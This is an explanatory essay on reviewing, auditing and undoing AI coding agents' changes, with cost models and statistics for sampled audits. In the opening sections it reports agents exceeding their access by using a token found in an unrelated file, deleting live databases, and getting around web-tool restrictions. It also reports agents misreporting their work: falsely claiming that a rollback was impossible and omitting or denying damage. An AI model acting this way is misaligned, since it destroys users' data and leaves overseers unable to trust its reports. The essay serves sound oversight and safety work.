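The best-known losses caused by coding agents involved data that reverting a commit could not restore. In July 2025, the founder of SaaStr, which runs events for software companies, reported that an agent on the coding platform Replit had deleted his application's live database during a code freeze. The agent then told him a rollback was impossible, according to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026). Replit's rollback nevertheless restored the data.

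In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, lost the database of the DataTalks.Club course platform while using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure according to a record of what exists. According to Fortune (2026), a setup mistake on a new laptop left the automation unable to identify correctly what was real and what was safe to delete. The agent's command deleted the live system, years of course data, and the automatic database backups. Amazon's support staff restored the data a day later from a copy they held internally. Grigorev's own account is titled *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, which suggests that the recovery had a lasting cost.

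In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and payments. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. When its credentials didn't match while it was working on the test system, it used a more powerful access token that it found in an unrelated file. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single request to the hosting company, Railway, erased the database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway later recovered the data from its own backups and changed its system to delay deletions.

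All three companies recovered their data from copies that the agent couldn't reach. Backups that the agent could reach didn't help Grigorev or Crane. Restoring the data also couldn't undo the hours that PocketOS's customers spent without a reservation system.

These cases arose while agents were doing ordinary tasks, not under attack. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) suggests that this is typical, since the same was true of the most consequential of 547 confirmed failures reported on GitHub.

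Other people have lost files permanently. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files. Among reports where the outcome was known, 23% involved total data loss and 17% partial loss, such as work not yet committed to version control. People are more likely to report a disaster than a mistake they fixed in a minute, so the true share of mistakes that destroy data is probably much lower. The exploits may also not have harmed anyone. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records, separates real harm from demonstrations for this reason.

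### How much the database matters

Kaya and colleagues, who develop a database tool, tested how much of the damage depends on the database. They gave six small AI models tasks with hidden hazards, such as freeing disk space or cleaning up test data stored beside live data. Across 9,468 trials on nine kinds of database, they counted only losses that the database's own recovery features couldn't undo.

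With default settings, agents permanently destroyed protected records in about 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite but in none of 432 on Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table. In more than half of the trials with a loss, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of one table. MySQL would probably have had fewer permanent losses in normal use, because the researchers had cleared the log that people use to rebuild its data.

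The researchers also ran 22 scripted mistakes on four databases with the minimum backups their vendors recommend, and these backups restored every protected record that was lost. They started each recovery immediately or after ten minutes. A real team may not notice a mistake for days, and restoring an old backup would then erase whatever customers have entered since it was made.

The agents did not report the damage reliably. In at least a fifth of the damaging trials, the agent left no usable report, usually because it ran out of turns before writing one. At least 4% of the reports the agents did write omitted or denied the change. Stronger models probably report more accurately, but a team should use the database's own records to check what happened. The Replit case shows that an agent can also be wrong about whether something can be recovered.

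### Actions taken before there is anything to review

The agents at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS did their damage by running commands. Requiring approval before merge would not have stopped them, because nobody had submitted a change for approval.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes several other ways this can happen. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

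In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world effects, but reverting code couldn't withdraw a tip the police had already received.

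A month earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment of more serious incidents during cybersecurity exercises. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Removing the package from PyPI would prevent new installations but wouldn't clean those 15 systems or undo the break-in. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records. These are extreme cases, because the models had been told to attack a target and that they had no internet access. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use.

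Finding all the incidents also took a long time. Version control lists every merged change, but an agent's actions outside it may appear only in the session transcript. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident from January 2026, which it found only after identifying more transcripts in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A team that doesn't keep transcripts may have no way to learn what it needs to undo.

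Blocking a dangerous action as the agent attempts it avoids this problem. Claude Code's automatic mode uses classifiers to do this, and Anthropic found that they would have stopped two of the three incidents it studied in depth.

### GoEX and reversible actions

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes building undo into the software that carries out an agent's actions, so that the agent can act first and a person can validate the result afterwards. It argues that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than to understand the code behind it. The proposal resembles commit-then-review, except that the person checks what happened instead of reading the code. The paper acknowledges that checking the result isn't always enough. One can judge a cake by tasting it, but for an audit report it may be better to check how someone produced it.

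GoEX relies on two safeguards. The first is an undo for each action. GoEX looks for a known reverse action in a table and, if there isn't one, asks a language model to write it. It records whether the reversal worked so that it doesn't repeat a failed one. For databases, users can instead have GoEX keep a transaction open until they accept or cancel it. This guarantees the undo, but it slows the system down and other users may have to wait.

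The other safeguard, damage confinement, is for actions that can't be reliably undone, such as sending email. GoEX limits what the agent can reach, so an agent asked to send a Slack message can access Slack but not the user's bank.

GoEX has a model write both the reversal for a database change and the small imitation database used to test it. Such a test can miss problems in the real data. For example, a 10% price cut turns $1.05 into $0.95 after rounding, and dividing by 0.9 to reverse it gives $1.06. An imitation database containing only whole-dollar prices wouldn't reveal the error. Patil and colleagues give no figures for how often the generated reversals worked.

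### What later systems add

Later systems plan the recovery of whole tasks. *POLAR* (2026) summarises two, SagaLLM and STRATUS. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS records actions and has a separate agent undo them. It uses a measure of severity to decide whether to keep or abandon a group of actions.

*Cordon* (2026) describes a system that makes reversible changes in a private copy and holds messages and other external actions in an outbox. The system checks the whole task before applying the changes or releasing anything from the outbox. In effect, actions that can't be undone need approval before release, though from software rather than a person.

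Undoing one agent's work is harder when others have acted in the meantime, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested a simple case by trying to undo an agent's edit to a file that someone else had since edited. Restoring a saved copy of the file always brought back the original text but erased the other person's work. Merging the versions restored the original text and kept the other person's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. In a database, undoing the creation of a table likewise deleted a row that someone had since added.

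Waghmare and Sufi also rated how reversible the effects of 536 agent tools are, from R0 (tools that only read) to R4 (effects such as disclosing information to outsiders). Of the 203 tools that could change something, 115 were rated R4, which is also the default when the effect is unknown. These ratings are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI model's help, only 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a less reversible class.

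Requiring a person's approval before any action that isn't exactly reversible may also cause frequent interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs, and it would have required 1,904 approvals. A simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have required 1,895. The runs came from general benchmarks, not from coding work, so a team's figures could be quite different.

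Few systems offer any undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. In experiments so far, software has been able to reverse many local changes if it saved the earlier state first. These experiments don't establish how often this works in a busy codebase, or whether it can undo what people outside have already seen.

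### A reversibility test for a change

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is responsible for the undo must be able to restore it alone, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. By this standard, the deletions at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS were not reversible, because each company needed its provider's help.

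A team can turn these requirements into a practical test and add checks for later changes and slow reviews:

1. **Code.** Revert the change in a private copy that includes everything merged since. The result should build and pass its tests.
2. **Running system.** Run the new version on a copy of the live data until it has written some records, then switch back. The old version should handle those records correctly.
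3. **Data.** List everything that the change can delete or overwrite, and everything the agent deleted or overwrote while making it. The team should have a complete copy that the agent's credentials can't delete, and should have practised restoring from it without losing newer data.
4. **Outside effects.** Check the change and the agent's transcript for messages, published files, payments and exposed secrets. Nobody outside the team should be able to receive or act on any of these before the review.
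5. **Time.** Compare how long each undo will keep working with how long the review may take. If backups last 30 days and reviewers are 33 days behind, the backup will be gone when they find the fault.

A change passes only if the team can answer every point, so "we don't know" counts as a failure. An agent can do most of these checks, but a person should decide what the agent's credentials must not give it access to.

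Teams can often redesign a change that would be hard to undo. The online shop could first release a version that saves each address in both the old and new forms, and remove the old form only after someone has reviewed that version and it has run without trouble. It could also hold the new receipts in an outbox until someone has checked a few of them.

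## What approval, full later review and sampled audit each cost and catch

A fault found after the merge does less harm if the change is easy to undo. A team still has to decide whether that harm is small enough to justify merging before review, and how many merged changes are worth reviewing afterward. A simple cost model helps with both decisions. It is only an illustration, with invented dollar amounts, because few teams could measure everything it needs.

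### What each rule costs

For a single change, let c be the cost of a person's time to read it and D the cost of making it wait for approval. (Earlier formulas used c for the effort of removing a fault and D for the hours of waiting.) Let p be the chance that the change contains a serious fault, and d the detection rate. L is the loss if a reader finds the fault after the merge, including the repair and any damage done by then. H is the larger loss if no reader finds it and it stays until it causes trouble in use.

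| Rule | Expected cost per change |
|---|---|
| Approval before merge | c + D + p(1 − d)H |
| Full review after merge | c + p[dL + (1 − d)H] |
| Audit of a share f of merged changes | fc + p[fdL + (1 − fd)H] |

Under approval, a fault the reader notices never enters the program, and one the reader misses costs H. Under full later review, a fault the reader notices costs L, because the team has already merged it. A sampled audit catches a fault with probability f × d, because the audit must include the change that contains the fault and the auditor must then notice it.

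Comparing the first two rows gives the same condition for merging first as before, now in dollars:

D > p × d × L

The other terms cancel because both rules pay for the same reading and miss the same faults.

This example uses p = 0.05, d = 0.6 and D = $40. The 5% is close to the 4.5% of agents' merges that, according to Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, needed a verified fix within 30 days. Many of those faults were probably minor, and other faults may never have come to light. The 60% is a guess, since nobody has measured how often people notice faults in agents' code. If L, the cost of a fault that a reader finds after the merge, is $500, approval avoids an average loss of 0.05 × 0.6 × $500 = $15 per change, so merging first saves the team $25. If L is $50,000, approval avoids an average loss of $1,500, far more than the $40 it costs. The two rules cost the same when L is about $1,333.

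The next table adds a value for H and a reading cost of $20 (ten minutes at $120 an hour). It also includes a trivial change, such as correcting a comment, with a much lower chance of a serious fault.

| | Ordinary change | Dangerous change | Trivial change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious fault (p) | 5% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Loss if found after merge (L) | $500 | $50,000 | $500 |
| Loss if never found (H) | $5,000 | $100,000 | $5,000 |
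| **Cost of approval before merge** | $160 | $2,060 | $64 |
| **Cost of full review after merge** | $135 | $3,520 | $25 |
| **Cost of a 5% audit** | $244 | $4,926 | $11 |
| **Cost of reading nothing** | $250 | $5,000 | $10 |

A team loses the least overall by requiring approval for the dangerous change, reviewing the ordinary one later, and leaving the trivial one unreviewed. It can sort most of its changes this way without precise figures because the losses differ so much. The choice is hard only when L is near the break-even point, where a wrong choice makes little difference.

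Baum, Kortum and colleagues (2017) reached a similar conclusion in *Comparing pre‐commit reviews and post‐commit reviews using process simulation*, with a much more detailed model of human development teams. Whether pre-commit or post-commit review was better depended on the team's circumstances, and in many situations the difference was too small to matter in practice.

### Why a sample is rarely the cheapest choice

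Reading a merged change costs c. With probability p × d, it turns a loss of H into a loss of L. Reading therefore pays when

c < p × d × (H − L)

For the ordinary change, the expected saving from reading is 0.05 × 0.6 × $4,500 = $135, well above the $20 cost of reading. For the trivial change, the expected saving is $5.40, which is less than the cost of reading it. The same comparison applies to every change with the same risk, so the cheapest share of them to read is either all or none. Reading 5% of the trivial changes would still lose money.

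Manufacturers that inspect parts get the same all-or-nothing answer, provided that somebody watches for signs that the production process has gone wrong. Agents' fault rates can also change without warning when a developer updates a model, and a team that reads none of its trivial changes wouldn't notice. A small audit can watch for this, and in the table it adds less than a dollar to the cost of each trivial change.

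A team that can't read every change worth reading should choose those with the greatest expected saving per minute of reading, rather than a random sample. Those changes are hard to identify. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the information available at merge differed only slightly between pull requests that later needed a fix and those that didn't. They cite a model by Rahman and Shihab that takes the code itself as input. Given one pull request that developers later modified and one that they didn't, it ranks the modified one as riskier about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy is useful for deciding which changes to read first, but far too low to show that the lowest-ranked changes are safe.

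Some projects already decide informally which changes to review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that merge some pull requests without review. They skipped review for 69% of agents' test changes, 41% of agents' restructuring and 25% of agents' bug fixes. The rates for human changes ranged from 8% to 14%. The paper suggests that projects choose what to review by perceived risk. They may underestimate the risk of test changes, though, since an agent that weakens a test can hide faults in many later changes. Auditing a sample of the unreviewed test changes would show whether agents are weakening tests.

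Reading a change also becomes less valuable the longer it is delayed. As a fault does its damage, L rises towards H and the saving from finding it shrinks. In a long backlog, the oldest unread changes may no longer be worth reading, even though they would have been on the day of the merge.

### What a 5% audit finds

Suppose a team audits a random 5% of its merges and the auditors notice 60% of the faults they read. The audit then has a 0.05 × 0.6 = 3% chance of catching any given faulty change. If the team has merged ten faulty changes, the probability that the audit catches at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%. If it has merged 100, the probability is 95%. On average, the team has merged 33 faulty changes by the time the audit catches the first.

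If 5% of changes are faulty, those 33 faulty changes come from about 670 merges. At 70 merges a day, Honeycomb's rate on busy weekdays, the first discovery would take nearly two working weeks. At Anthropic's September peak of more than 30,000 merges a day, the team would merge 670 changes in about half an hour. But a 5% audit would require about 250 hours of reading every day.

An audit can therefore reveal a common problem but is unlikely to stop a rare one. If an attacker plants a single backdoor, a 5% audit has at most a 3% chance of catching it, and probably less, because the attacker will have tried to hide it. A team can improve the odds by auditing, say, half of the changes to its login code and 1% of the changes to its documentation. But somebody has to read every change if a single fault could be disastrous.

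The auditor should also be someone new to the change. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that in 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, the user who submitted the request also merged it, compared with 57.6% of human ones. Someone else may have reviewed some of these before the merge, but for the rest, a colleague's audit would be the first review by another person. The team should also draw the sample after the merge, so that nobody knows in advance which changes will be audited.

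### What 300 clean audits show

Suppose the team audits 300 random changes and finds no serious faults. If 1% of its changes contained a serious fault that the auditors would notice, the chance of 300 clean audits would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the rate of such faults is below about 1%. In general, if n audits find nothing, the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons and takes it from a 1983 article by the statistician Hanley.

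The limit depends on how many changes the team audits and hardly at all on how many it merges. A team learns about as much from 300 random audits whether it merges 3,000 changes or 300,000. At ten minutes each, those audits take 50 hours, so a large company can measure its fault rate by reading a tiny share of its changes.

However, the rule limits only the rate of faults that the auditors can detect. If they notice 60% of faults, the true rate could be as high as 1.7%, and if they notice 10%, it could be as high as 10%. The team can't distinguish careless auditing from good code without measuring how many faults the auditors notice. It can do this by adding changes with known faults to the auditors' pile, keeping those changes out of the real program, and counting how many the auditors report.

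The 1% limit is close to the worst fault rate that fits the evidence, and the likely rate is much lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that treating such a limit as the actual rate, to be safe, can backfire. If a team put 1% into the cost model as the detectable fault rate, reading an ordinary change would be worth 0.01 × $4,500 = $45, so the team would read every one at $20 each.

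A Bayesian estimate combines the audits with a prior, a statement of how plausible each rate seemed beforehand. If every rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally plausible, 300 clean audits give an expected rate of 1/302, and reading is worth about $15. The Jeffreys prior, also common among people who claim no prior knowledge, gives about half that rate, and reading is worth about $7.50. If reading cost $10, it would be worthwhile under the first prior but not the second. Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior that includes what people know, which for a coding team would be test results and the record of earlier versions of the agent, among other things.

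Audits of this size also can't detect small changes in quality. At a detectable fault rate of 3%, 300 audits would find about nine faults. If another 300 found 15 the following month, the agent might have become worse, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Faults with a common cause

Faults introduced by the same model version often share a cause, so an auditor who finds one can have an agent search for the rest. The all-or-nothing result assumes instead that finding one fault gives no information about the others.

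Suppose a team merges 2,000 ordinary changes, and 100 of them mishandle time zones in the same way. Suppose also that finding one of these lets the team find the rest early enough to save $4,500 on each.

| Share read | Cost of reading | Chance of finding at least one example | Expected net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2,000 | 95% | about $427,000 |
| 11% | $4,400 | 99.9% | about $445,000 |
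| 100% | $40,000 | nearly 100% | about $410,000 |

When faults share a cause and the team can search for the rest after finding one, sampling beats full review because further reading finds nothing new. The best share to review in this example is about 11%. If the 100 faults were unrelated, full review would find 60 and save $230,000 after the cost of reading, while the 5% audit would find three and save $11,500. The case for sampling therefore depends heavily on how many faults share a cause and whether the team can search for them.

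Reviewers' mistakes may also have a common cause. Perhaps 60% of reviewers would recognise the time-zone mistake whenever they saw it and the other 40% never would. If one person does the whole audit, the chance of finding an example drops from 95% to about 60%, and reading all 2,000 changes would not raise it. Splitting the sample among several auditors avoids most of this problem, unless they all have the same gap in their knowledge.

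### Phabricator's comparison of review and audit

Phabricator, a set of tools for software projects, supported both "review", meaning approval before merge, and "audit", meaning reading after merge. Phabricator's *Audit User Guide* explains that a team can merge and deploy code without waiting, "while still doing code review eventually". The tool records whether each commit is still unaudited, has been approved or has had a concern raised about it, so unlike Apache's mailing list, it distinguishes a commit that somebody read and accepted from one that nobody read.

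The developers clearly preferred review to audit. Their comparison is still in the *User Guide* for Phorge, a later version of the software under a new name. The guide recommends review wherever possible, with audits as a supplement for less important changes as an organisation grows, and calls this advice "super biased". It argues that authors waiting for approval have a strong reason to keep changes small, explain them well and fix problems quickly. After the merge, they have much less reason to respond, and a suggestion to take a different approach is harder to adopt.

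In the model, these effects mean that approval may prevent more faults than later review with the same amount of reading. If d₁ is the share that approval prevents and d₂ the share that later review finds and gets fixed, merging first is cheaper when

D > p × [d₂L + (d₁ − d₂)H]

At Apache, reviews after merge raised about a quarter fewer issues than reviews before it. If d likewise fell from 60% to 45%, later review of an ordinary change would cost about $169 while approval would still cost $160, making approval the cheaper rule. A modest drop in attention is enough to reverse the result because each additional missed fault costs H.

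An approver whose colleagues are waiting may instead notice only 10% of faults, while an auditor with no deadline notices 60%. Approval would then cost $285, more than twice as much as later review and more than no review at all. A team should measure both rates on its own code before relying on either.

Phorge's point about authors' incentives is weaker for agents, which can start on a repair as soon as somebody reports a problem. Agents also make it cheaper to switch to a different approach, at least until many later changes depend on the old one. But Phorge also argues that authors can work on other changes, even dependent ones, while they wait for review. Agents can do this too, which reduces D. If waiting costs less than $15 per change instead of $40, approval is cheaper than later review for ordinary changes, even when it catches no more faults.

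### Google's large automated changes

Google had to deal with huge numbers of machine-made changes long before coding agents existed. When it replaces a widely used function, it may have to edit hundreds of thousands of places in its code. Wright's *Large-Scale Changes* describes how automated tools made such edits so easy to produce that a single engineer could burden reviewers across the company.

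Google responded by reviewing the plan before the edits. The engineer writes a short proposal, and a committee of about a dozen people discusses it and occasionally advises that a clean-up isn't worth doing. After approval, a program called Rosie splits the work into small changes, runs every test that each change might affect, and sends each change to a reviewer. Rosie also limits how many changes from one project can be outstanding.

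At first, Google usually sent each piece to the people who owned that part of the code. According to Wright, these owners trusted the engineers behind the edits too much and often gave the changes only a cursory look. Google now sends owners a change only when it needs their knowledge of the code. The rest go to a "global approver", an expert who knows what the edits should look like and writes automatic checks for them. Changes that pass these checks go through without anyone reading them individually, and the expert examines the exceptions. Google can merge thousands of changes a day this way.

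Chromium's *Chrome Large Scale Changes* describes a similar process, limited to low-risk, uncontroversial edits to the browser's code. After the plan is approved, a second person approves the whole set of changes with one command and spot-checks some of them, so the sampled audit happens before the merge.

Spot-checking a batch of edits made by the same tool greatly reduces the reading cost per change. If an expert paid $120 an hour spends ten hours checking a batch of 5,000 changes, reading costs 24 cents per change, compared with $20 when every change is read. A spot-check is also informative about the unread changes, because a mistake in one edit is likely to appear in others.

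An agent that makes 5,000 edits one at a time may make a different mistake in each. A team can instead have the agent write a program that makes the edits. People then review the plan and the program, check some of the results and look at the exceptions. This works only for repetitive changes, because new features don't follow a pattern that anyone could approve in advance.

### Control before harm and liability after it

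Economists have studied a similar choice in accident control. A government can regulate a dangerous activity in advance, or allow it and make people pay for any harm they cause. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

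Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) puts most of this into mathematics. Someone chooses a level of care x, measured by what it costs, and more care lowers the probability p(x) of an accident. If an accident would do harm h, society wants to minimise x + p(x)h. The person who might cause it faces a lawsuit with probability q and can pay at most y, so they minimise

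x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

People take too little care if q is below 1 or the harm exceeds what they can pay. A regulator can require more care, but in Shavell's model it can't see how much harm each person might do, so it has to set one standard for everybody. That standard is too strict for low risks and too lenient for high ones.

Approval before merge resembles regulation, and an audit with consequences for the change's owner resembles liability. If reviewers audit 5% of changes and detect 60% of the faults in them, the chance that the owner is held responsible for a fault (q in Shavell's model) is only 3%, assuming nothing else would expose it. An engineer also can't cover a loss of $50,000, let alone the harm from a leak of customers' data. Shavell's model therefore supports requiring approval for dangerous changes, even if the team could revert the code.

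Liability has an advantage over regulation when the person doing the work knows more about the risk than the regulator. A committer who wrote the change usually had that knowledge, but an engineer who hasn't read an agent's change may not have it.

Shavell finds that combining liability with regulation is generally best when liability provides some incentive but not enough. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would otherwise need, because liability leads people with riskier activities to exceed it. If liability is too weak to have that effect, regulation should be used alone. Similarly, a software team with a light approval rule would need owners who add their own checks to riskier changes. If they don't, the rule has to be stricter.

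### Olken's audits of village roads

An experiment on corruption in Indonesia shows that the prospect of an audit can change behavior. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 villages that were each about to build a road with public money. Government auditors normally examined about 4% of such projects. Before construction began, Olken told a random selection of the villages that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a public meeting.

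To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads, estimated the materials and labour used, and compared the cost with what each village had reported. They also built short test roads to learn how much sand and gravel disappears without theft. Missing spending averaged 27.7% in villages with the usual chance of an audit and 19.2% in those expecting one. Most of the promised audits took place after the engineers had finished measuring, so the difference mainly reflects the threat of an audit rather than corrections by auditors.

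The comparison is discouraging for a team considering a 5% audit, because the villages that lost 27.7% already faced a 4% chance of an audit. Olken suggests that a 25% or 50% chance might have brought most of the benefit of a 100% chance, but the experiment didn't test this. Theft is also deliberate, whereas an engineer who merges an agent's faulty change may not have had time to read it.

The effect of the audits also depended on their consequences. Auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of villages, but most were poor paperwork, and there was rarely enough evidence for a prosecution. Audits reduced missing spending most where the village head faced re-election within two years, to an estimated 6%. People also adapted to what the auditors examined. The auditors didn't check who got the jobs, and in villages expecting an audit, relatives of the project head became 14 percentage points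 more likely to work on the road. Olken thinks this was probably another form of corruption but can't rule out that the relatives were better workers.

### Whom an audit can deter

Deterrence works only on someone with something to lose, so it can't work on the agent itself. Telling an agent that someone may audit its work might make it more careful, but that would be the effect of an instruction, which the team could test like any other. Audit findings can also improve an agent's work if the team turns them into instructions and tests. If a developer trained a model on the findings, the model would learn to avoid the faults that auditors notice, and perhaps to produce more of those they miss, much as corruption in the villages may have moved to hiring.

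The engineer who owns the change can be deterred from skipping the reading, but a small audit does little by itself. In the earlier example, an engineer spent about 5.6 hours reading for each fault prevented. If faults could come to light only through a 5% audit, the engineer would have a selfish reason to read only if being caught were worse than losing about 185 hours. If every change were audited, that threshold would be about nine hours.

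Heavier penalties would close the gap but also give people a reason to hide mistakes. A team can instead avoid blaming people for faults, as LLVM does with reverts, and still hold owners to duties within their control, such as saving the agent's instructions and recording truthfully whether anyone read the change. An auditor can check these quickly. Olken's results suggest these checks may also be informative, since villages with better administration scores had less money missing.

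A model's developer can do more than anyone else to prevent a recurring fault, but it has the least to fear from one team's audit. Shavell notes that people may escape a lawsuit when the harm they cause is widely dispersed or hard to trace to its source. A flaw that wastes a few hours of work at each of 1,000 companies causes this kind of harm. Published audits could give developers more reason to prevent such flaws, because customers could use them to compare model versions.

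No paper appears to have reported a random audit of merged agent changes, and companies that run such audits may keep the results private. The closest published work covers selected groups, such as the 30 merged performance fixes that Qi and colleagues reran. If 50 companies each audited 300 merges by the same model version, they could pool the 15,000 results to distinguish a detectable fault rate of 3% from one of 3.6%. They would have to agree on what counts as a serious fault. They would also have to report the type of task, because a version used for harder work would otherwise look worse than it was.
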